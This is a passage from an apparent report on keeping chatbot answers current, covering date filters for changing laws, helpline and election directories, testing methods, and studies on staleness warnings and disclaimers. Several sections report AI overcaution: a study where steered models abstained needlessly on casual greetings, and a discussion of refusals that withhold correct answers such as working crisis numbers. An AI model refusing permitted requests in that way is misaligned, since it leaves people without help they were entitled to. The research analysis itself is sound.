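The ranking step in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* no longer has to consider time and ignores publication dates, so a page cannot rank higher by looking new. The system makes three ranked lists of the remaining passages, based on exact keywords, similarity of meaning and a standard formula for word frequency. A passage in position *r* on a list earns *w*/(60 + *r*) points, where the weight *w* is 3, 2 or 1 respectively. A passage that comes first, fourth and second therefore scores 3/61 + 2/64 + 1/62, or about 0.097.

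A filter is stricter than a preference for recent pages because it excludes any version outside its validity period, however well that version matches the question. The filter therefore works very well when *g* is right, but a wrong *g* does a lot of damage because it removes the correct version altogether.

### Three hard questions for the filter

Every question in the German and French tests had a date. Users often leave the date out or write something like "yesterday", which a program that looks only for written dates will miss. A language model can convert "yesterday" into a date if the operator tells it what day it is. When a question gives no clue about the date, systems usually assume today, which is right for a helpline number but risky for a question about a past event.

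For example, a worker writes on 5 December 2026, "I lost my job in the autumn. How long do I have to claim?" If the filter uses that date, it returns only the six-month limit, which is wrong for a September dismissal. It is safer to filter by the range of days, *a* to *b*, in which the event could have happened. The system then keeps every version whose start date *s* is on or before *b* and whose end date *e*, if it has one, is on or after *a*. For an autumn dismissal this leaves both limits, so the chatbot should ask for the exact date. If only one version remains, or all the remaining versions lead to the same answer, it can reply without asking.

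A question can also contain more than one date, so the system first has to identify which event determines the rule that applies. If the German tenant had received notice in December 2024 and objected by email in January 2025, a program that used the notice date would have applied the signed-letter rule to a valid email.

The filter handles a rule that is not yet in force better than a web search does. Many web articles discuss Britain's new six-month qualifying period for unfair dismissal, and a model could easily present it as current law before it starts on 1 January 2027. Cymbler and colleagues call this mistake "future-law leakage", though they did not test it. The filter drops the new version because its start date is later than *g*, so the model gives the current two-year period.

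To mention the coming change as well, the system has to look up the next version after *g* and pass it to the model with a label such as "applies from 1 January 2027". This works only if the database stores rules before they take effect.

A rule that a court has suspended defeats the basic filter. On 2 May 2026, the US rule allowing mifepristone without an in-person visit would have passed the filter, although a court had blocked it the day before. To handle such cases, the database has to store periods of suspension as well. If a court suspends a rule from day *u* to day *v*, the rule applies on *g* only if

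*s* ≤ *g* ≤ *e*, and *g* is not between *u* and *v*.

The formula is simple, but someone has to enter *u* within hours of the order and *v* within hours of its end. A collection that copies official texts will not contain either date. News sites reported the mifepristone orders at once, so a web search would have helped a patient more that week than a perfect archive of the rule.

An advice system therefore has reason to take a rule's text from a versioned source and then search the news for court orders that affect it. The search should name the rule and the governing date. If a news report says the rule has been suspended, the system should check the court's order, because the report may be out of date.

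## When should a system use a maintained directory instead of writing the fact itself?

A model can miscopy a phone number or add an older one from its training, even when it is given the right page. An operator can avoid this by having a program copy the number from a maintained directory and display it unchanged. This works best for short facts that are the same for everybody in one place and that a named organisation keeps current. Crisis lines and polling places fit that description, but most legal advice does not.

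Futurism tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with messages from a supposed user threatening suicide. Rufus often recommended a hotline, but the phone numbers were frequently wrong. Some had the wrong number of digits, so they were probably invented rather than out of date. Copying numbers from a directory prevents invented ones, and it also prevents outdated ones as long as somebody maintains the directory.

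### From request to contact

A directory system works in four steps:

1. A detector decides whether the user's message calls for a fact in the directory.
2. The system works out which place the request concerns.
3. A program finds the entry for that kind of request and that place.
4. The program displays the entry, and the model writes only the text around it.

Claude's crisis banner offers local services from a helpline directory maintained by ThroughLine, a New Zealand company. The banner appears when a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai, finds signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, according to Anthropic. ChatGPT also shows ThroughLine's helplines based on the user's location, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*.

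For the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI added voting information to ChatGPT from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects election data. The information includes registration deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, with links to official sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October, two weeks before Election Day, that the integration was live.

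Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes other ways to use the same data. A chatbot can send voters to a trusted page, as Claude.ai's banner does with Democracy Works' TurboVote, or it can give the dates itself and link to the page for the next steps. The organisation argues for giving answers directly because people rarely click on links after reading an AI summary. It has an interest in chatbots using its data, but the argument is plausible, since a banner helps only voters who notice it and follow the link.

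Nobody seems to have measured whether the integration reduced stale answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June audit came before the launch.

### Who checks the entries?

ThroughLine lists 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ThroughLine says it regularly collects information from the helplines themselves. It also tests selected phone numbers, text numbers and web addresses, and makes daily corrections when helplines get in touch.

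ThroughLine's older *FAQ's* page listed a nine-month cycle for these checks with helplines. If 10% of contacts changed each year, as in the earlier illustration, checking every nine months would alone leave just under 4% of entries stale on average, or about 60 of 1,600. The real number could be lower because some helplines report changes between checks, but a helpline that has closed may have nobody left to report the closure.

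Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data* describes how the organization's researchers start with state and local election websites and ask officials when those sites are missing or unclear. They compare official sources where more than one exists and track legislation in every state. Democracy Works (2026) reports that they monitor changes continuously and can pass on an emergency move of a polling place on Election Day, but it gives no fixed interval for rechecking each entry. Tracking legislation would not reveal a court ruling, so the researchers would have to learn of it from officials or their websites.

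A directory can have a named maintainer without anyone guaranteeing its entries. Under Find Helpline's *Terms of Use* (2025), ThroughLine offers its public directory "as is", makes no promise of accuracy and limits its liability to $100. AI companies that license the data may have negotiated stronger terms.

Products that rely on the same directory provider can also fail together. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ThroughLine. Richardson explains in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google also uses data from Democracy Works. A shared provider can spread both corrections and mistakes to several chatbots.

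### Corrections in the model's instructions

Anthropic wrote one helpline closure directly into a model's instructions instead of using a directory. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Claude app's instructions for this model in November, tells it to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA, because NEDA "has been permanently disconnected". The recommendation is right, but the reason is not quite accurate, since the Alliance took over the old number. The instruction also omits the Alliance's phone number, so the model still has to recall it or look it up.

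The same instructions are stricter about over-the-counter medicines for children. The model must look for the product's label online and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, and should send the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A helpline system needs a similar rule for when the directory is unavailable. But a written instruction is less reliable than a program that copies the entry, because the model may not follow it.

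### Testing the whole chain

A perfect list is no use if the system never consults it. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the requests it should, the system finds the right place for 95% of those, and 96% of the entries it then displays are current. The share of users who get a working local contact is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 82%.

Raising the share of current entries to 99% would bring this to 85%, while raising recognition to 99% would bring it to 90%. The operator therefore needs to test each step separately to know which one to focus on improving.

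**The system does not recognise the request.** In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's health product showed its banner for the 988 crisis line. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and tried each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four descriptions, and for none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

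For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the patient's need for a crisis line. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer chatbots recognise obvious signs of suicide risk better but still struggle with subtle cues in longer conversations.

Testers can copy this method by changing details that should not matter and counting how often the contact appears. They should also include harmless messages, because a detector that flags every message would otherwise get a perfect score. They should repeat a request later in the same conversation, too. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours, so a user who dismissed it may have to rely on a number the model writes.

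A maintained directory will still give the wrong contact if the system looks up the wrong country. In a study from Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, 23 chatbots suggested emergency care, and 18 of them first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline. A tester should send the same message from several countries, with and without naming the place. One test should have a user in Spain ask on behalf of a friend in Canada, to check that the chatbot gives a contact that can help the friend. If the place is unknown, the chatbot should ask or link to an international directory instead of assuming the United States.

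Tests should also cover places missing from the directory. Only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline, according to ThroughLine. Democracy Works covers elections only in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. For a voter in a smaller town, the system should give the election office's contact details instead of letting the model guess the election rules.

**Claude.ai's crisis banner is missing from the API.** Updates to the Claude app's instructions do not apply to the API either, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*. Another company's chatbot built on Claude may therefore lack the eating-disorder correction, and it won't have a crisis banner unless the company builds one. To check for these differences, evaluators can send identical messages through the app and the API and compare everything that appears on the screen, including banners.

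Developers can get voting locations free through Google's Civic Information API, as Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* notes. Helpline listings are harder to get, because ThroughLine bans commercial use of its public directory without permission.

A maintained directory can also go out of date, so a tester can draw 100 entries at random and confirm them with the organisations. If all 100 are right, the share of wrong entries in the whole list is probably below 3%. The tester should also separately check the contacts shown most often, since an error in the entry for the main US crisis line would affect far more people than one in a rarely used entry.

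An accurate list can still fail to reach the chatbot. ThroughLine's API returns an error when a developer exceeds the daily limit, and an app that keeps its own copy may miss later corrections. Testers should block the connection and see whether the model answers from memory. They should also change a dummy entry and time how long the app keeps showing the old version.

A user could see the current crisis number in a banner and an old one in the model's answer below it. According to Tech Policy Press, Claude's crisis resources can appear in either place, and its election banner appears in addition to the generated text. To test for outdated information, a program can extract every phone number and deadline from the full screen and compare them with the directory. A person then checks any that don't match. An operator can run the same comparison before the user sees the answer and replace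 any crisis number that is not in the directory.

### Does the law require a current number?

California's crisis-referral law does not expressly require a maintained directory. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may offer a companion chatbot only if the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that "refers the user to crisis service providers" if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The law does not require anyone to check the contact or match it to the user's location, and it sets no deadline for correcting it.

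From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued. That count will not measure how many users reached anyone, because it includes referrals to disconnected lines.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Someone who reached a dead number could reasonably argue that the chatbot had not referred them to a crisis service provider, but an explicit duty to keep contacts current would be easier to enforce.

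An earlier version of the bill required regular audits by an independent third party, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the enacted law does not. Those audits would have checked compliance with the bill's provisions, so they might not have covered outdated numbers.

The law also leaves out some chatbots that people in crisis may use. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes those used only for customer service. A shopping assistant such as Rufus would probably fall outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as part of a wave of chatbot bills, but nobody seems to have identified one that requires the contact to be current.

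### Where a directory stops being enough

A directory can have thousands of entries if its staff can check each one against an official source. Democracy Works can cover thousands of elections this way because officials decide the dates and polling places. But a directory becomes much harder to maintain when the answer depends on the user's circumstances. If *k* yes-or-no facts can each change the answer, the directory may need up to 2ᵏ entries, which is 16 for four facts and 1,024 for ten.

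Conciliation can extend the deadline for claiming unfair dismissal by different lengths of time for different British workers, so no single stored date would suit everyone. A system would need the rules with their dates, the worker's answers to several questions and a program to calculate the deadline. A directory also can't store the outcome of the German tenant's objection, because whether hardship justifies staying in the flat is a matter of judgement.

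In such cases a directory can still supply contact details for a tenants' association or employment adviser. These have to be listed separately from crisis lines, because crisis counsellors can't replace a legal adviser. A system that responds only to the distress in a message about eviction could send the tenant to a working crisis line without answering the question about the deadline.

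## Do warnings that information may be out of date help?

A directory covers only short facts that somebody keeps checking. For other questions, a chatbot may have only its training to rely on, and its operator may resort to warning that the answer could be out of date. Such a warning is useful if it appears more often on outdated answers than on current ones and the user can act on it. Nobody seems to have measured how well deployed chatbots' warnings meet either condition.

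### Five ways to respond

Suppose a worker loses their job in Britain on 2 October 2026 and asks a chatbot in early December how long they have to claim unfair dismissal. The model's training data ended in June, it has no search tool, and it has learned only the old three-month limit. It could respond in one or more of these ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
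| Targeted warning | "Tribunal time limits change, and this one may have changed since my training." |
| Dated statement | "As of June 2026, the limit was three months." |
| Referral | "Confirm the limit in the official tribunal guidance." |
| Refusal | "I can't confirm the current limit, so I won't give one." |

The blanket disclaimer is the easiest to add because it is the same under every answer. For the same reason, it doesn't show the worker, as the targeted warning does, that the time limit is more likely to be wrong than the advice to keep the dismissal letter.

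The dated statement is still true after the limit changes, and the worker can compare its date with the date of the dismissal. But the date has to be right, and some models misstate their own cutoffs by years. For a phone number from a directory, a program can instead show the date when somebody last checked it.

Refusing to answer avoids the risk of giving outdated information, and a referral gives the worker something to do. Claude's instructions on children's medicines combine the two when the model can't find the official label.

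### What can a model know?

A model whose training ended in June has no data on a helpline number that changed without notice in August. It can still sensibly warn that phone numbers can change and, if it has today's date, that its information is several months old. But the warning can't show whether this particular number has changed.

The current date has to come from outside the model. Anthropic has supplied it to Claude at the start of each conversation in its apps. The newest facts a model learned in training are a poor guide to the date. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried to infer the year from models' answers about when recurring events last happened, the estimates were scattered and much too early.

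Asking a model what it knows doesn't work well either. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of the facts that simple guessing strategies could not predict, but claimed to know only 38% of the whole set. It chose the right answer for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know.

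Unlike GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B overstated how recent its knowledge was. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge of facts up to early 2023. Warnings based on the models' own claims would appear on many of GPT-5's correct answers and be missing from many of Llama's wrong ones.

A model's internal state may be a better guide than its claims to whether an answer is out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this using facts such as who governs a country or coaches a team, each labelled by whether it had changed after a model's cutoff. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it answered, then tested the classifier on other facts.

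The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. Methods based on the models' confidence or on signs of a wrong answer averaged only 0.49 to 0.56, because a model's confidence can be as high for an outdated answer as for a current one.

The classifier learned from examples of later changes and presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, so this result doesn't mean that the models knew about events after their training. One such sign is how often a post changes hands, but a formula based on that alone scored 0.71 on facts where the classifier scored 0.91. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of questions, the classifier found 63% of the outdated answers and the formula found 49%.

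The method may work less well for the contacts that matter most. Its score fell to 0.78 for the quarter of facts that appeared least often with dates in a large collection of training text, and a local shelter's phone number probably appears with dates just as rarely. Elbadry and colleagues tested only small models and have not yet tried laws or medical guidelines. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see the model's internal state.

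### Sorting questions by how long their answers last

An operator can also look only at the question and ignore what the model knows. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to separate questions with lasting answers from those whose answers change. Their 4,757 questions came mostly from users of an AI assistant. Linguists labelled the questions, and the team translated them to test seven languages.

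The classifier averaged 0.91 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines how many questions of each type it finds with how often its labels are right. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the twelve general models, scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, while random labels would score 0.64. An operator therefore doesn't need a large model to classify the questions.

The classifier labelled lasting answers as changeable twice as often as the reverse, so most of its mistakes would lead to needless warnings. For example, it labelled the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. But it also labelled the answer to "Which tea is the healthiest?" as lasting, and a similar mistake about a medicine could mean that a user doesn't get a warning they need.

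A warning triggered by the type of question will often appear on a correct answer, because an answer that can change may not have changed. On six older question sets, the classifier's prediction of whether an answer could change was no better than chance at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. This was a hard test, since at most 18% of the questions in any set had changeable answers.

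Safety advice can also change, even when it looks permanent. In October 2025, for example, the American Heart Association changed its advice on how to help someone who is choking. Pletenev and colleagues did not test medical or legal advice separately. Until somebody does, an operator would be safer treating all medical instructions, legal rules and contacts as changeable.

The same judgement can trigger a search instead of a warning. Pletenev and colleagues found that whether a question's answer changes over time predicted when GPT-4o searched the web much better than the uncertainty measures they tried. If the search works, the user gets the current answer and doesn't have to check an old one.

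### Tests that reward holding back

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention, which means holding back a definite answer, in 20 models. It used 20 sets of questions, including FreshQA, the regularly updated test of changing facts. If FreshQA's answer to a question had changed between 28 October and 18 December 2024, the model was supposed to abstain. Otherwise, it was supposed to answer.

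A model could follow that rule only by luck. Suppose two companies are equally likely to replace their chief executives, and one does so in November. A model trained before then can't tell which company made the change, so it should warn when asked about either chief executive, but the benchmark would count one of those warnings as a mistake.

The main results don't count cases where a model abstained when it should have answered. They report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, so a model that abstained on every question would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculated how often abstentions were appropriate, but gave this less attention because most models did well on it.

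The benchmark's AI grader counts an answer with a caveat about the knowledge cutoff as an abstention, just like a refusal. A high score therefore doesn't show whether users got an answer they could use. The grader's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, but its prompt included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could have biased its grades.

On FreshQA, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often on questions they should have declined to answer. Across the benchmark, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Instructions describing when to abstain made models do so more often, without causing many more needless abstentions. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

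Pushing models harder to abstain can make them do it too often. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports what happened when researchers altered models' internal states to make them hold back more. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on sets of subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about fast-changing facts, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on casual conversation openers, which gave no reason to abstain. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", one altered model replied that it had no earlier conversation or context. A test made up only of questions that deserve a warning would have missed this needless abstention.

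### How to score warnings

A fair test has to count warnings on current answers as well as on stale ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that are stale, *h* the share of stale answers with a warning, and *f* the share of current answers with a warning. The chance that a warned answer is stale is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

and the chance that an unwarned answer is stale is

*p*(1 − *h*) / (*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

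In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 10% are stale, and the model warns on 80% of the stale answers and 20% of the current ones.

| | Stale | Current | Total | Share stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |
| Without a warning | 20 | 720 | 740 | 2.7% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Users should be much more careful with an answer that carries a warning, because it is about eleven times as likely to be stale as one that doesn't. If the model warned on every answer, *h* and *f* would both be 1, and 10% of warned answers would be stale, the same rate as for all answers. The same is true whenever *h* and *f* are equal, so warnings on a random quarter of answers don't help users decide which ones to check.

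Even in the good case, 180 of the 260 warnings are false alarms. If only 2% of the answers were stale and the model warned on the same shares of stale and current answers, only 7.5% of the answers with warnings would be stale. Warnings therefore look less reliable to users as a chatbot's answers improve, even if the model places them as well as before.

The benefit also depends on whether users check the answers. If a quarter of those who see a warning do so, and every check succeeds, they will correct 20 of the 100 stale answers. Another 45 users will check an answer that was already right.

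A tester can measure *h* and *f* with the dated answer keys described earlier by recording whether each answer is stale and whether it has a warning. Refusals need a separate count, as in the German statute study, because a user who gets no answer is in a different position from one who gets an answer with a warning. The test also needs many stale answers. If a model warns on 16 out of 20 stale answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true warning rate is about 58% to 92%.

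Warnings matter most on answers that could do serious harm. A model could reach a high *h* by warning whenever it gives the old US suicide line number, which still connects, while giving no warning for the few helplines that have closed. The tester should therefore report *h* separately for contacts that no longer work, missed deadlines and less harmful errors.

### How often do chatbots warn?

Nobody seems to have counted how often deployed chatbots warn that their information may be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that based its health guidance on older, less protective thresholds without a caveat that they might be out of date, but this is a single example.

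The closest figures are for medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions three times each to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

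The decline is clear, but its starting point comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so a model that switched from disclaimers to such advice would appear to have become less cautious. They also accessed the models through APIs, so they would have missed any notice displayed on a chatbot's website.

The disclaimers were less common where an error would be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports frequent disclaimers, but they seemed to depend more on the chatbot and the date than on the patient's complaint.

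Losing these disclaimers may not have deprived users of much information about whether an answer was out of date, because "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer is current or outdated.

### What developers' rules say

Developers' published rules deal more with uncertainty than with the age of information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

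A rule to express uncertainty is hard to apply to stale facts, because a model may not be uncertain about them. Elbadry and colleagues' results suggest that a model that follows such a rule by warning only when its confidence is low would still miss many outdated answers. A better rule would also require the model to consider the kind of fact and how much time has passed.

Anthropic warns on a support page that its models may lack accurate information about events after their training cutoffs. The warning is general, and most people who ask Claude a question will never see the page.

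Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, the Claude app's instructions for that model in 2024, had an older and more selective rule. It told the model to leave out a caveat if the information probably appeared many times on the internet. That makes sense for invented facts, since a model is less likely to make up something that appeared often in its training data. For stale facts, the rule can remove a caveat that readers need, because the old choking advice appears on far more pages than the new advice.

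Outsiders can't fully check the current rules. For its newer models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core instructions, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

### Do people notice warnings and act on them?

Most people remember a prominent label, but some report seeing one when there was none. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who saw a label saying that the chatbot was AI recalled it afterwards, and 79.1% of those who saw a more specific disclosure about the chatbot's intent to persuade recalled that. But 29.5% of those who saw no label also reported seeing one. More encouragingly, the specific disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive.

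Asking people how much a disclaimer influenced them is unreliable. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people read short pieces of advice and rate the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the advice more. Todkar also suggests that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. This is plausible, but the differences between disclaimer positions were too small to show it.

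A larger experiment found that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without changing what they do with its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot designed to take their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust in it. But those banners did little to change how convinced users were that they were right, and did not make them more willing to repair the relationship.

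Flattery may be harder to resist than an outdated fact, because a user can check a phone number on the helpline's website in a minute but can't look up whether they were in the right. A warning that information may be out of date could therefore work better than these banners did, though none of these three experiments tested one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle wrong AI answers. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations alone made people rely more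 on both right and wrong answers.

These results favour a targeted warning with a link over a blanket disclaimer. It is less clear whether the type of fact matters, because none of the studies in the review compared how cautious people were with different kinds of content.

People also need help deciding when to doubt an answer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 medical conversations with a chatbot, five of which contained advice the researchers considered wrong. Depending on the wrong answer, between 11% and 36% of participants judged it accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. However, the conversations differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers. People also may not do what they say they would.

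### When a warning costs more than it helps

Warnings that information may be out of date are better suited to legal deadlines than to emergencies, because a deadline usually leaves time to read the official guidance. When someone is choking, a caveat before the instructions only delays the rescue. A person whose abusive partner monitors their phone may not be able to search safely for a shelter's new number.

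Frequent false alarms can also make later warnings less effective. In the worked example, a user who checks every answer that carries a warning will find no error in about seven out of ten. They may reasonably stop checking, and then the warning no longer protects them when an answer is out of date.

Refusing to answer has a bigger downside than warning because it also withholds correct answers. If the model in that example refused wherever it would otherwise have warned, it would block 80 stale answers and 180 current ones. That may be justified for a dose of children's medicine, where a mistake could be serious and a pharmacist can supply the answer, but it could be terrible for a crisis line. For example, a chatbot that refused to give the old US suicide line number would withhold a number that still works.

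A warning may do little to protect the operator either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

For urgent questions, the system should look up the fact before answering and warn that the information may be out of date only if the lookup fails. If it can't confirm a crisis line's number, it can give the local emergency number first, then the unconfirmed number with a short note that it may have changed. The caller then has another way to get help if the crisis line no longer works.
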